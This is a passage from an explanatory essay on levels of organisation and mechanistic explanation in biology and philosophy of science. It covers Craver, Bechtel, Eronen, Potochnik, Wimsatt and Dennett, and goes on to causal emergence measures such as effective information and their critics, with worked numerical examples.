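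Causation also usually runs in one direction. A virus causes spots on the skin, but the spots don't cause the infection. The relation between a mechanism and its components, however, runs both ways, because any change in the mechanism is also a change in at least some of its components. If a whole and its part each gave the other its properties at the same moment, neither could act until the other had acted. Craver and Bechtel grant that none of these arguments is decisive, because someone could adopt a broader concept of causation.

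They call what happens instead a mechanistically mediated effect, which combines ordinary causation with the relation between a whole and its parts. Suppose that Hal starts playing tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Nerve signals, which are themselves part of playing tennis, make his muscles contract. Contraction turns ATP into a related molecule, ADP, and the additional ADP allows the cells to break down glucose faster. Although the activity of a whole person seems to have changed what his cells do, these steps leave nothing for the game as a whole to cause.

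The same analysis works from the bottom up. When a general dies of a heart attack, the heart stops, oxygen no longer reaches the other tissues, and they stop functioning. This process is the general's death rather than a cause of it. But a virus that kills the general can be an ordinary cause because, although it is much smaller than the general, it isn't one of the general's components.

Some apparent exceptions come from ambiguous words. "Long-term potentiation" can mean the whole process of strengthening a synapse or the stronger synapse that results. The opening of NMDA receptors is part of the process, so it can't cause the process, but it helps cause the stronger synapse.

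Craver and Bechtel also claim that all causes act within a level, which is harder to defend. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, gives a counterexample from the eye. A light-sensitive cell releases glutamate from small sacs, and the glutamate attaches to binding sites on receptors in the next cell. The glutamate acts on the binding sites, but the two are parts of different components of the mechanism, so they are not at the same level by Craver and Bechtel's definition.

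Eronen keeps the narrower claim that a whole does not cause changes in its own parts. This claim is compatible with many cases that biologists call downward causation. For example, some biologists say that a higher level acts on a lower one when the voltage across a cell's membrane opens an ion channel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward has argued that the voltage and the state of the channel are distinct variables. The channel isn't a part of the voltage, so the voltage can cause it to open.

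### Does nature have levels at all?

Eronen would stop talking about levels of mechanism altogether. The eye has two types of light-sensitive cell, rods and cones, which contain the same kind of ion channel doing the same job. Yet on Craver and Bechtel's account, a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are not at the same level in any sense. If a looser rule put all of a mechanism's direct components at one level, the outer segment of a rod, which may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules, would be at the same level as a single sodium ion, which is at least ten million times smaller.

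Eronen proposes that we identify which things are components of which, and separately describe their size and how fast they interact. Neuroscientists often work this way already. For example, two representative review articles on memory and long-term potentiation, the example Craver uses, do not mention levels.

Povich and Craver reply that they have kept the part of the ordinary idea of levels that matters for explanation and discarded the confusions. Craver also told Eronen that the theory needs to determine only when two things are at different levels, not when they are at the same one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "level". Eronen's wording seems safer, because saying that a receptor is a component of a synapse doesn't suggest that all receptors form a layer. But size and speed can't replace every use of "level". Biologists find it useful to talk about the cellular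 level even though cells vary greatly in size.

Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, makes a broader objection. Ranking things by parts and wholes often gives a different order from ranking them by size or speed, though people expect the rankings to agree. An elephant and a speck of its waste differ greatly in size, but both are parts of the same ecosystem. A soldered joint in an old water pipe deforms very slowly, but the whole water system can fail suddenly as a result, so the larger event is the faster one. A sodium ion may be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water, so ranking it by what it belongs to would change its level whenever it moved. Potochnik concludes that nature contains nests of parts within larger parts within wholes, but no layers that line up from one nest to another.

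Defenders of levels have two main replies. First, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that critics are attacking Oppenheim and Putnam's picture, which has few supporters today, and that biologists know their levels have exceptions. Second, they say that levels are a useful heuristic even without a precise definition. In 2018, Daniel Brooks and Eronen himself argued that thinking in levels encourages scientists to divide a system into parts and to look for influences they had overlooked.

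Potochnik answers that scientists can do both without assuming that nature has levels. Thinking in levels may lead them to neglect causes that cross scales, which they might notice if they thought in terms of networks instead. Potochnik seems right that an investigation of parts and wholes doesn't need the word "level". Potochnik also suspects that outside influences and irregularity are more common than orderly hierarchies, but this is only an impression, and investigators would have to test it one system at a time.

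Some causes dominate at particular scales. In work Potochnik cites on where species spread, chance matters most over a few metres, interactions between species over about a kilometre, habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate over distances close to the size of a continent. But ecologists have to identify the causes before they can draw these boundaries, and the boundaries may be different for another process, so knowing a system's scale does not by itself show which causes to look for.

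### When to look up, when to look down and when to stop

Looking up from a system to its context helps investigators work out what the system is doing. Nick Chater and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols. Finding its algorithm after realising that it adds is much easier than working out from the algorithm that it adds. Researchers identified the neural integrator in a similar way. Recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and the researchers already knew how velocity and position are related in a moving eye. Bechtel and Shagrir add that context is not always so informative, and that Marr was too optimistic about how easy it would be to interpret.

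Studying a part in context also provides a check on experiments that isolate it. Neuroscientists study long-term potentiation in thin slices of hippocampus and in cells grown in a dish. Craver warns that a part may behave differently in these conditions than in a working brain, so neuroscientists also need to study it in an animal that is learning.

Studying the level below shows how the system does what it does and when it will fail. In the feedback model, the eye's drift depends on the strength of the feedback, so knowing that the network computes an integral isn't enough to predict it. An investigator has to study the cells and their connections to find out what sets that strength.

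More detail does not always improve an explanation. Craver and Bechtel describe a man, Ignatius, who pushes a cart of hotdogs to a street corner. The hotdogs arrive because they are in the cart and he pushed it. Tracing the forces between all their molecules would add nothing useful and make this explanation harder to see.

Detail can also be unnecessary when the parts do matter. Bechtel and Shagrir discuss a design in which two components inhibit each other. Biologists have found it in many gene networks, and models show that it can act as a switch under a wide range of conditions. In a simple version, *x* and *y* are the amounts of two substances, and each reduces the production of the other:

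d*x*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *y*²) − *x*  and  d*y*/d*t* = *a*/(1 + *x*²) − *y*

The constant *a* is the maximum rate of production. If *a* is 1.5, both amounts settle at 0.86 wherever they start. If *a* is 3, one settles at 2.62 and the other at 0.38, and whichever starts ahead stays ahead. Once *a* passes 2, the system can therefore store one of two states, like a light switch.

To tell whether this system works as a switch, an investigator needs to know whether *a* is above or below 2. Measuring *a* to three more decimal places rarely helps, and neither does a full chemical description of the two substances. The chemical description could still be essential for finding a drug that blocks the system. Investigators usually judge how much detail they need case by case, although some researchers have proposed measures for comparing scales of description.

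## Why would regular behaviour be concentrated at certain scales?

Wimsatt has argued since the 1970s that some scales of description are naturally better than others, which would make it easier to choose how much detail to include in an explanation. In a 1976 essay on reductionism and the mind-body problem, he described levels of organisation as "local maxima of regularity and predictability" among the possible ways of organising matter. Behaviour at each level is therefore more regular and predictable than at slightly different scales, or under slightly different ways of grouping matter, though not necessarily than at all others.

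Every water molecule, for example, has the same composition and a limited range of possible states. An arbitrary clump of forty atoms from the same glass of water has no fixed composition and soon drifts apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wimsatt also expected levels like that of molecules to be the most probable states of matter. He thought that if the world started again from somewhat different conditions, natural selection and other selection processes would tend to produce the same levels.

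### Peaks, troughs and noise

Wimsatt drew several possible worlds as curves, with size increasing from left to right and height showing how regular and predictable things of each size are. *Supplement to Levels of Organization in Biology* (Eronen and Brooks 2023) describes three curves from his 1976 essay. The first has equally high peaks at atoms, molecules, large molecules, single-celled organisms, small animals, large animals, and societies and ecosystems, with a trough halfway between each neighbouring pair. The second rises and falls at random, and a note beside it suggests that the variables may be the wrong ones. The third, which Wimsatt labelled "OUR WORLD?", peaks at the same places as the first, but the wave flattens as size increases.

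On this guess, atoms are far more regular than anything slightly larger or smaller, while the peaks in regularity for animals and societies are low and broad. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt 1994) adds that this pattern holds only in the middle of the size range. Very small things may become diffuse again because of quantum mechanics, and astronomical objects may again be well defined.

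Wimsatt expects the peaks to flatten because larger systems can interact in more ways, which creates more exceptions to any generalisation. Larger things of the same kind can also differ more in what they are made of. Australia's marsupial "squirrels" resemble squirrels on other continents because they live in a similar way, although the two are only distantly related. A generalisation about squirrel behaviour can cover both, but it will be looser than one about water molecules.

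### Why there might be peaks

One reason is that different forces dominate at different sizes. When an object doubles in length, its surface area increases fourfold and its volume eightfold. A cube one millimetre across therefore has a thousand times as much surface for its weight as a cube one metre across. So weight matters more to large objects, and forces that act on surfaces matter more to small ones, which is why some insects can stand on water.

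Wimsatt uses dust and bacteria to illustrate what happens between peaks. Water molecules constantly hit a particle from all sides. The hits almost cancel out on a large object, but not on a very small one, so the small one wanders erratically. This is called Brownian motion. By the standard formula, a sphere one micrometre across in water at room temperature typically drifts about its own width in a second along any given line, while a sphere one millimetre across drifts about a thirty-thousandth of its width. Dust and bacteria of the same size wander in much the same way although they have little else in common, so knowing what such a particle is made of hardly helps to predict where it will go.

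Levels are more than a convention, because investigators have to discover the sizes at which new kinds of behaviour appear, and those sizes are unevenly spaced. Wimsatt imagines a simpler scheme that adds a new level every time two similar things are put together, which would arrange all of nature in a perfectly regular hierarchy. But starting from one water molecule, it would take about 35 doublings to reach the number in a small bacterium, and hardly any of the groups along the way would have distinctive behaviour of their own.

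Another reason comes from Simon's argument about stable subassemblies. If complex things form mostly from smaller stable units, matter will accumulate at the sizes of those units. Wimsatt takes this to rule out a world without levels.

The third reason is that things tend to interact with others at their own level. People deal with other people, tables and computers, and rarely with a person's cells or a computer's memory chips. Wimsatt points out that people and computers are opaque because we usually notice the lower-level details only when something goes wrong.

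There are exceptions, which he calls level leakage, and investigators can exploit them. Around 1980 he belonged to a group of users programming a Hewlett-Packard calculator whose system software was supposed to be inaccessible to them. A bug in some early models let users create instructions that the company had never intended. These instructions worked on every calculator of that type and could control individual elements of the display. But using them required much more knowledge of the machine, and mistakes could crash it.

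### Telling a good choice of units from a bad one

If Wimsatt is right, investigators can tell they have chosen good units when simple generalisations hold for them and slightly larger or smaller units give messier results. For example, when the four variables from the discussion of near-decomposability are grouped into their two pairs, each pair's average changes at a rate that depends only on the two averages.

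Now suppose that an investigator treats the first three variables as one unit, with average *E*, and the fourth as another. With the same couplings as before, the rate of change of *E* is:

d*E*/d*t* = ⅓[(*x*₄ − *x*₃) + 0.01(*x*₄ − *x*₁) + 0.01(*x*₄ − *x*₂)]

If the four variables are 6, 6, 0 and 0, *E* is 4 and falls at a rate of 0.04. If they are 0, 6, 6 and 0, *E* and *x*₄ have the same values as before, but *E* falls at a rate of 2.02, about fifty times as fast. An investigator who recorded only *E* and *x*₄ would think that the system was erratic, although it obeys exact equations. Smaller units are no easier to predict, because predicting *x*₁ alone requires knowing *x*₂ and, to a lesser extent, the other two variables.

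A set of units can obey a simple generalisation without being a good one. Because this system is symmetrical, pairing *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄ also gives averages that obey a simple equation, in which each average moves towards the other at a rate of 1.01 times the difference between them. But *x*₁ and *x*₃ can remain far apart for a long time, so their average is a poor guide to either. Investigators would discover this only if they checked the units in a second way.

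### Robustness

Wimsatt uses robustness as a general test of whether something is real. Something is robust if investigators can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three methods each give a wrong answer 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases.

Now suppose that a shared bias misleads all three in a tenth of cases, and that each errs independently 20% of the time in the rest. The chance that all three are wrong is:

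0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107

That is about 10.7%, more than thirteen times as high as before. Adding more methods with the same bias could never reduce it below 10%.

Shared biases can be hard to notice. Wimsatt gives the example of intelligence tests, whose designers chose questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests. Agreement between an old test and a new one is therefore weak evidence that either measures intelligence, even if they have no questions in common.

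The bacterial mesosome is a more complicated case. Biologists once thought it was a new structure inside bacteria, which appeared under the electron microscope after several different treatments. But its size and number depended on how they prepared the sample, in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell. By the mid-1980s biologists knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and had strong evidence that these were membrane folds caused by the preparation. Wimsatt cites the philosopher Sylvia Culp's argument that the test of robustness worked as it should here, because support for the mesosome as a natural structure stopped growing while independent evidence that it was an artefact accumulated.

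### Perspectives and causal thickets

Wimsatt does not expect to find clear levels everywhere. When the relations between parts and wholes become too complicated, he proposes dividing a system into perspectives, which are incomplete accounts of the system, each based on a particular set of variables. For example, anatomists, physiologists and geneticists can each study a whole organism, but what one studies is not a part of what another studies.

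Sometimes even perspectives overlap so much that nobody can tell which one a problem belongs to, which Wimsatt calls a causal thicket. Depression is a plausible example, since a drug that acts on nerve cells, a change in how someone thinks, and the loss of a job can all affect it, and each can affect the others. Wimsatt wrote that the "neurophysiological, psychological, and social realms are mostly thickets", with only occasional problems orderly enough to treat within one level or perspective. He attributed this to the many causal connections among their components, both within and between levels.

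This counts against the hope that the mind will divide as neatly as a molecule does. But James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, offers a more optimistic reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, scientists meet any unfamiliar complex system as a thicket, then gradually prune it into perspectives and possibly into levels. So a system might look like a thicket because they still know little about it. Fermentation would once have looked like one, and biochemists eventually worked out its reactions. That is a reason to keep trying with the brain, though one case is only weak evidence that the attempt will succeed.

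### Do causes stay within a scale?

Craver objects that nobody has tested Wimsatt's hypothesis, and that many causes act across scales. For example, planets attract individual molecules into their atmospheres. Gravity has influenced human evolution, and it affects both what a person does and the tiny crystals in the inner ear that help with balance. Physicists can also predict facts about gases from facts about molecules.

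Craver also finds that the diagrams combine two separate ideas. Things at one level are supposed to be made of things one level down, but the diagrams place small and large animals at successive peaks, and large animals aren't made of small ones. Craver counts ten features in Wimsatt's account, including size, composition, forces, theories and the instruments scientists use, and doubts that they go together neatly.

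The examples of causes crossing scales don't refute Wimsatt, who claimed only that such causes are less common than causes within a level. Testing this claim would require counting the regularities at each scale, and it isn't clear how to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he doesn't specify whether to count only causal regularities or also others, such as regularities about what things are made of. In Brownian motion, for example, the path of a single dust particle is unpredictable, but the average distance that such particles travel follows a precise law. Whether dust belongs in a trough or on a peak therefore depends on which of these facts one counts. The encyclopedia suggests that robustness reduces the problem, because levels that show up by many different criteria don't depend on any one of them, but how many such levels exist is still an open question.

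Wimsatt's idea does not need the word "level". Critics who prefer to talk about scales of size or time can still accept that regularities cluster at some points on those scales. In this form, the idea is a useful guide for investigators, who can test it one system at a time even if nobody ever draws the curve for the whole world.

### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar idea about beliefs and desires in *Real Patterns* (1991). People predict one another's behaviour very successfully by attributing beliefs, yet nobody can point to a structure in the brain that matches each belief. Dennett argues that beliefs can still be real as patterns in behaviour. A pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item.

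One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Another method is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. If 1% of the dots are changed, an efficient code needs only about 73 bits for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730, which still saves some space. At 50% this method saves nothing because the pattern has disappeared.

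He also uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours switched on turns on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square turns off. These rules determine everything that happens. Yet someone watching the grid will soon notice gliders, groups of five "on" squares that regain their shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. It is much quicker to predict where a glider will be by following its path than by applying the rules to every square, but the prediction fails if something gets in the way.

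Gliders fit Wimsatt's description of a good unit because the simple rule of movement applies to the five squares together, and no three of them would travel by themselves. The Game of Life also resembles a trained network because anyone can read its complete state and still not know which patterns to look for.

Dennett and Wimsatt differ over how many patterns to accept. Dennett allows that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, perhaps one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact about which is correct. Since data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, his view could admit a great many patterns. Wimsatt's requirement of independent detection is stricter, and safer for someone looking for the components of a mechanism. Mesosomes, for example, were a pattern in photographs of bacteria, and mentioning them would have shortened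 a description of the photographs, but other evidence showed that they were not a feature of the living cell.

### Regularities that hold within limits

A regularity can also be local in the sense that it holds only under certain conditions. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched, but only until the spring deforms. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that a generalisation like this can explain even though it is not a universal law. It only needs to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The spring generalisation meets this requirement because pulling the spring further increases the force, within limits. The link between barometers and storms does not, since pushing a barometer's needle down does not bring on a storm.

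Invariance comes in degrees. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, while the van der Waals equation allows for their size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the two equations give almost the same pressure in 25 litres. They give about 25 and 22 atmospheres respectively in one litre, and about 246 and 70 in a tenth of a litre. The van der Waals equation holds over a wider range, but the ideal gas law is accurate enough when the gas is thin.

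Wimsatt, in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, expects most generalisations about organisms and machines to be "sloppy", because parts vary within tolerances, and "gappy", because parts sometimes fail. Evolution and engineering tend to select whatever works well enough, often enough, so an exceptionless law about a mechanism is usually an idealisation.

Some mechanisms fail more often than they work. In *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005), the philosopher Jim Bogen gives the example of nerve cells releasing transmitter. At many synapses, most electrical pulses release none. When a pulse does release some, the mechanism explains how. Bogen concludes that neither causes nor mechanisms have to be regular. Holly Andersen replied in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (2012) that mechanisms can be regular in several ways and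 to different degrees. For example, a synapse that usually fails to release transmitter may still fail at a steady rate.

Whether transmitter release looks regular also depends on how many synapses one considers. Suppose that each synapse releases transmitter for 20% of pulses, independently of the others. At least one of ten synapses will then respond to 89% of pulses. If there are a hundred synapses, an average of 20 will respond to each pulse, and the number will usually be between 12 and 28. The receiving cell may therefore get a fairly dependable signal even though each synapse is unreliable. A working synapse will release nothing for five pulses in a row about a third of the time, so an investigator studying a single synapse needs to observe more pulses than that before concluding that it doesn't work.

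## Can the most regular scale of a system be measured?

Wimsatt's curves show regularity peaking at certain scales, but he gave no way to calculate the curves' height. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi used a measure called effective information to compare descriptions of the same system at different scales. They found that a description with fewer states can score higher than the most detailed one, and called this causal emergence. If they are right, researchers could calculate the best scale for describing a system. Critics reply that the higher score comes from an assumption in the calculation.

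### Effective information

The calculation needs a transition table, which lists the probability of every possible next state for each state of the system. An experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, lets it take one step, and measures how much the new state reveals about the one they set. Setting the states matters because, as The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* points out, one variable can predict another without affecting it. The formula is:

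EI = *H*(next) − *H*(next | set)

*H* is uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter set. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once they know.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it always stays where it is. If the experimenter sets each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing that the experimenter set one of the first seven leaves log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits, of uncertainty, while knowing that they set the eighth leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.807 = 2.456 bits, so effective information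 is 3 − 2.456 = 0.544 bits.

The experimenter can also use a coarse-graining, which treats groups of states as single states. They now set each group equally often, choosing equally among the states within it:

| Description | Effective information |
|---|---|
| All eight states | 0.544 bits |
| {1–3}, {4–7}, {8} | 0.918 bits |
| {1–7}, {8} | 1 bit |
| {1–4}, {5–8} | 0.015 bits |
| One group of eight | 0 bits |

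The next state can only show whether the system started in the eighth state. A yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely, as they are with the groups {1–7} and {8}. The grouping {1–4}, {5–8} scores badly because it mixes the eighth state with three that behave differently. The system lands in {1–4} four sevenths of the time if it started there and three sevenths of the time if it started in {5–8}, so the outcome reveals almost nothing about the start.

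Hoel searched all possible groupings and found a maximum of 1 bit, for {1–7} and {8}. Slightly finer or coarser groupings score lower, as one would expect at one of Wimsatt's peaks.

A coarse description can score higher than the full one even in a system without randomness. Another of Hoel's examples has six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. Their behaviour is completely predictable, but many different states lead to the same next state. The full description scores 2.43 bits and the best coarse one scores 3.

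### The equal-weights objection

Setting each group equally often changes how often the experimenter sets each state. The experimenter sets the eighth state one time in eight in the full description, but half the time with the groups {1–7} and {8}. If the two groups keep their original weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the score is again 0.544 bits, as it is for the three-group description with its original weights.

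This follows from a general result in information theory that merging states cannot increase the information if the weights stay the same. The higher score also does not require grouping, since an experimenter who uses the full description but puts the system in the eighth state half the time also gets 1 bit.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised this mismatch between the weights. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that the equal weights have nothing to do with the system being studied.

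Hoel defends them with an idea from communication theory. Suppose a sender has a similar system with four states, three that change at random among themselves and one that never changes. The sender could try to send two bits per step by using all four states as separate signals, but the message would contain many errors. With only two signals, "one of the three" and "the fourth", the sender can send one bit per step without errors. On this view, a coarse description works like an error-correcting code and uses more of the system's capacity.

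Eberhardt and Lee answer that capacity describes how a sender ought to use a channel, and a natural system may not behave like an efficient sender. The calculation therefore identifies potential emergence, and we need evidence about which states occur to tell whether it is actual. Hoel had allowed that nature might supply the right inputs to some systems, but that would also need evidence in each case.

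His other defence is that ordinary experiments use equal weights. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to use equal weights when studying the switch, but a weaker reason to compare the resulting score with one from a different experiment on the atoms and attribute the difference to scale.

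Despite this objection, the calculation can still show that merging the first seven states loses no information about what happens next, and that mixing in the eighth loses nearly all of it. With either set of weights, the grouping {1–7}, {8} scores at least as high as the full description, while {1–4}, {5–8} scores only 0.015.

### Mixed groups and different time steps

In the eight-state example, the merged states all behave in the same way. Effective information can also be highest when they don't. Eberhardt and Lee give a system with these transition probabilities:

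| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full description scores 0.6787 bits, and merging the first two states raises the score to 0.6788. Hoel's standard counts this as causal emergence, although state 2 is five times as likely as state 1 to lead to state 2. The effect of setting the merged group therefore depends on which of its two states the experimenter uses. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to measuring the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease when two kinds of cholesterol have different effects. The result depends on the mixture, and an average over equal amounts of each kind may not describe any real patient.

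The best grouping can also depend on how often the experimenter records the system's state. In another three-state system from the same paper, merging the first two states gives the highest effective information when the experimenter records every step, but keeping all three separate gives the highest when they record every second step. A description that follows the system's own organisation should not change so easily with the rate of measurement, although different time scales can reveal different processes.

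Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether a coarse description could have extra causal power. Nobody can change a group of states without changing the detailed state, a difficulty Baumgartner and Gebharter also raised about intervening on wholes. Someone who could track every detail could, in principle, make all the same predictions and interventions. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is only epistemic, meaning it concerns what people can know and explain. He suggests using effective information to find Dennett's real patterns. This reading fits the arithmetic better than the claim of extra causal power, since the full description can also reach 1 bit.

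### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which appeared in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). It starts from two properties of a description with *n* states:

determinism = 1 − *H*(next | set)/log₂ *n*

specificity = *H*(next)/log₂ *n*

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when the effects of different states overlap little. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, which equals effective information divided by log₂ *n*, the maximum for a system with *n* states.

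The revised theory also follows a path from the full description through successively coarser groupings, and credits each one with whatever it adds to the score. It no longer has to choose a single best scale. Here is the path for the eight-state example if the seven random states join one group one at a time:

| Number of groups | Effective information | New score | New score with original weights |
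|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 7 | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.251 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.311 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.406 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.579 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.544 |

The full description contributes 0.181, and the last merger contributes 0.421, more than half of the total gain. Hoel calls such a system top-heavy. He uses the formula for uncertainty to measure how widely a system's gains are spread across steps. The result is zero when one step contributes the entire gain. Of two otherwise similar systems in the 2026 paper, the one with an extra intermediate structure scores 2.56 bits and the other scores 1.67.

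Hoel still recommends equal weights but says the revised theory can detect emergence without them. The last column of the table supports this, since the score rises from 0.181 to 0.544 with the original weights. But it rises only because the divisor falls from 3 to 1, while the information stays at 0.544 bits. The new score measures efficiency, and a coarse description can be more efficient simply because it has fewer states to distinguish.

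An example in Hoel's earlier paper shows what this leaves out. A switch with two positions that perfectly controls a lamp has 1 bit of effective information, while a dial with 256 positions that perfectly controls a lamp's brightness has 8. Hoel argued then that a measure of causation should reflect this difference, but the new score is 1 for both. He now suggests that investigators who want a single detailed description can add the number of states back into the calculation, though they would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

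### Searching every grouping

A path covers only some of the possible groupings, and even a system with eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all possible groupings in *Engineering Emergence*. They credit a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping that can be merged to form it.

In one six-state system, the full description scores 0.63. One division of the states into three groups lowers the score to 0.13, while another division into suitable pairs raises it to 0.84. The score therefore depends much more on which states are grouped together than on the number of groups. A five-state system has 52 possible groupings, of which only five receive credit. The grouping with the most credit separates the starting state, the two states that form a cycle, and the two end states.

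Jansma and Hoel also designed systems to have particular profiles. In some, credit is spread over many scales, while in others only one of 877 groupings receives any. A system can therefore have a single privileged scale, but these examples don't show how common such systems are, since Jansma and Hoel built them to have one.

A grouping can receive credit without being a local peak in the score. In the eight-state example, every merger on the path raises the score, so every grouping receives credit. But only the last is a peak, because each of the others scores lower than the next one. To test Wimsatt's idea, investigators would have to compare each grouping with slightly coarser ones as well as finer ones.

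### Rival measures

Some researchers measure information in a system's normal behaviour instead of setting its states equally often. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) propose a test that takes the information a feature of the whole system carries about its own future and subtracts the information each part individually carries about that future. Suppose that three switches change at random, except that the number of "on" switches stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. No single switch helps to predict whether the next number will be odd, but the current number predicts it perfectly. If odd and even are equally common, the test gives 1 bit.

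Hoel objects that such measures depend on how varied the observed behaviour is. A ring of components that copy one another carries little information if it nearly always starts in the same state, even though every component controls the next. The alternative is a measure that depends on the experimenter's weights instead.

In 2025, Jiang Zhang and colleagues published a measure that avoids searching through groupings. It uses the transition table's singular values, which show how strongly the differences between present states carry over to the next step. The eight-state table has two singular values of 1 and six of 0, a correct sign that two groups are enough. Zhang and colleagues compare the average of the non-zero values, here 1, with the average of all of them, here 0.25. The method is much faster than a search, but it still needs the full table.

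The most direct claim about peaks comes from Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*. Chen argues that in systems with local interactions, effective information should be highest for blocks of intermediate size. Averaging over a larger block removes more noise, but an influence takes time to cross the block, so a very large one responds weakly to an intervention. In the main derivation, effective information is at least:

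½ log₂(1 + *C s*² *ℓ*<sup>*d*</sup>)

Here *ℓ* is the width of a block, *d* is the number of dimensions, *s* is the strength of the response, and *C* is a constant. If *s* falls quickly enough as blocks grow, this expression rises and then falls. But the expression is only a lower limit, so the quantity itself may have no peak.

Chen also tested two simulations on 64-by-64 grids. The first was the Ising model, in which tiny magnets tend to align with their neighbours. The second had 400 agents that influenced one another through marks they left behind, as ants do with scent trails.

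| Block width | Ising model (bits) | Agents (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.685 | 0.755 |
| 8 | 1.316 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 1.458 | 0.745 |
| 32 | 1.084 | 0.725 |

The peak in the Ising model is clear, since the standard error is about 0.016 at width 16 and 0.051 at width 32. The standard errors for the agents are about 0.05, and the difference between widths 8 and 2 is only 1.4 times its own standard error, so that peak is doubtful. Even a clear peak would support only part of Wimsatt's view, because he expected several peaks at the sizes of different kinds of thing, whereas Chen predicts one and compares only square blocks.

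*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's first theory as a special case of a broader framework. It also discusses later versions, which require a coarse description to predict the detailed states to within a chosen accuracy as well as have high effective information. Another criterion in the framework is whether the coarse description reproduces the system's behaviour over time. These conditions guard against choosing a description that is very regular but leaves out most of what the system does.

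### Brains and trained networks

Jansma and Hoel restrict their analysis to systems whose transition probabilities are "already known in their entirety". Their largest system had 40 states, and they have yet to apply the method to empirical data. Researchers rarely know all these probabilities for an opaque system. A system of twenty parts that can each be on or off has about a million states, so a table of its transition probabilities would have about a trillion entries. To fill it in by experiment, researchers would have to put the system into every state many times, which nobody can do with a living brain.

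Researchers who study brain recordings therefore have to estimate what they need. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) presents a method for learning a coarse description from data and applies it to brain scans that track blood flow. The equal-weight interventions in such a study take place in the fitted model, not in the brain. A high score could reflect the brain's organisation, the averaging done by the scanner, or the kind of model the researchers chose to fit. Rosas and colleagues applied their measure to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. This avoids simulated interventions, but the result describes only the behaviour that occurred during the recording.

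In 2016 Hoel proposed a more direct test, in which researchers measure effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons and look for the scale where it is highest. The definition of effective information would require them to control every neuron in a group.

Artificial neural networks are easier to measure in one respect, because anyone with the weights can calculate what follows from any state. Earlier research found that effective information changes as a network learns, and Hoel suggests using the revised theory to study the structure of deep networks. Chen suggests that language models may be easiest to understand at the scale of groups of units, but tested only the two simulations. The main obstacle is the number of states, which is enormous even for a few hundred on-off units, and real units can take many more than two values.

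Researchers can still test a particular grouping without a complete table. Eberhardt and Lee require states in the same group to have the same or very similar effects. An investigator who suspects that certain states belong together can set the system to several of them in turn and compare what follows. In the eight-state example, what follows is the same whether the system starts from state 2 or state 6, but obviously different if it starts from state 8. This test doesn't require equal weights or a search through every grouping, but the investigator needs another way to find the proposed grouping and can check only a sample of its states.

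## How does the method perform on systems whose workings can be checked?

Nobody can look up how a brain works, so neuroscientists can't easily tell whether their methods have found the real mechanism. One way to test the methods is to use them on a system people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

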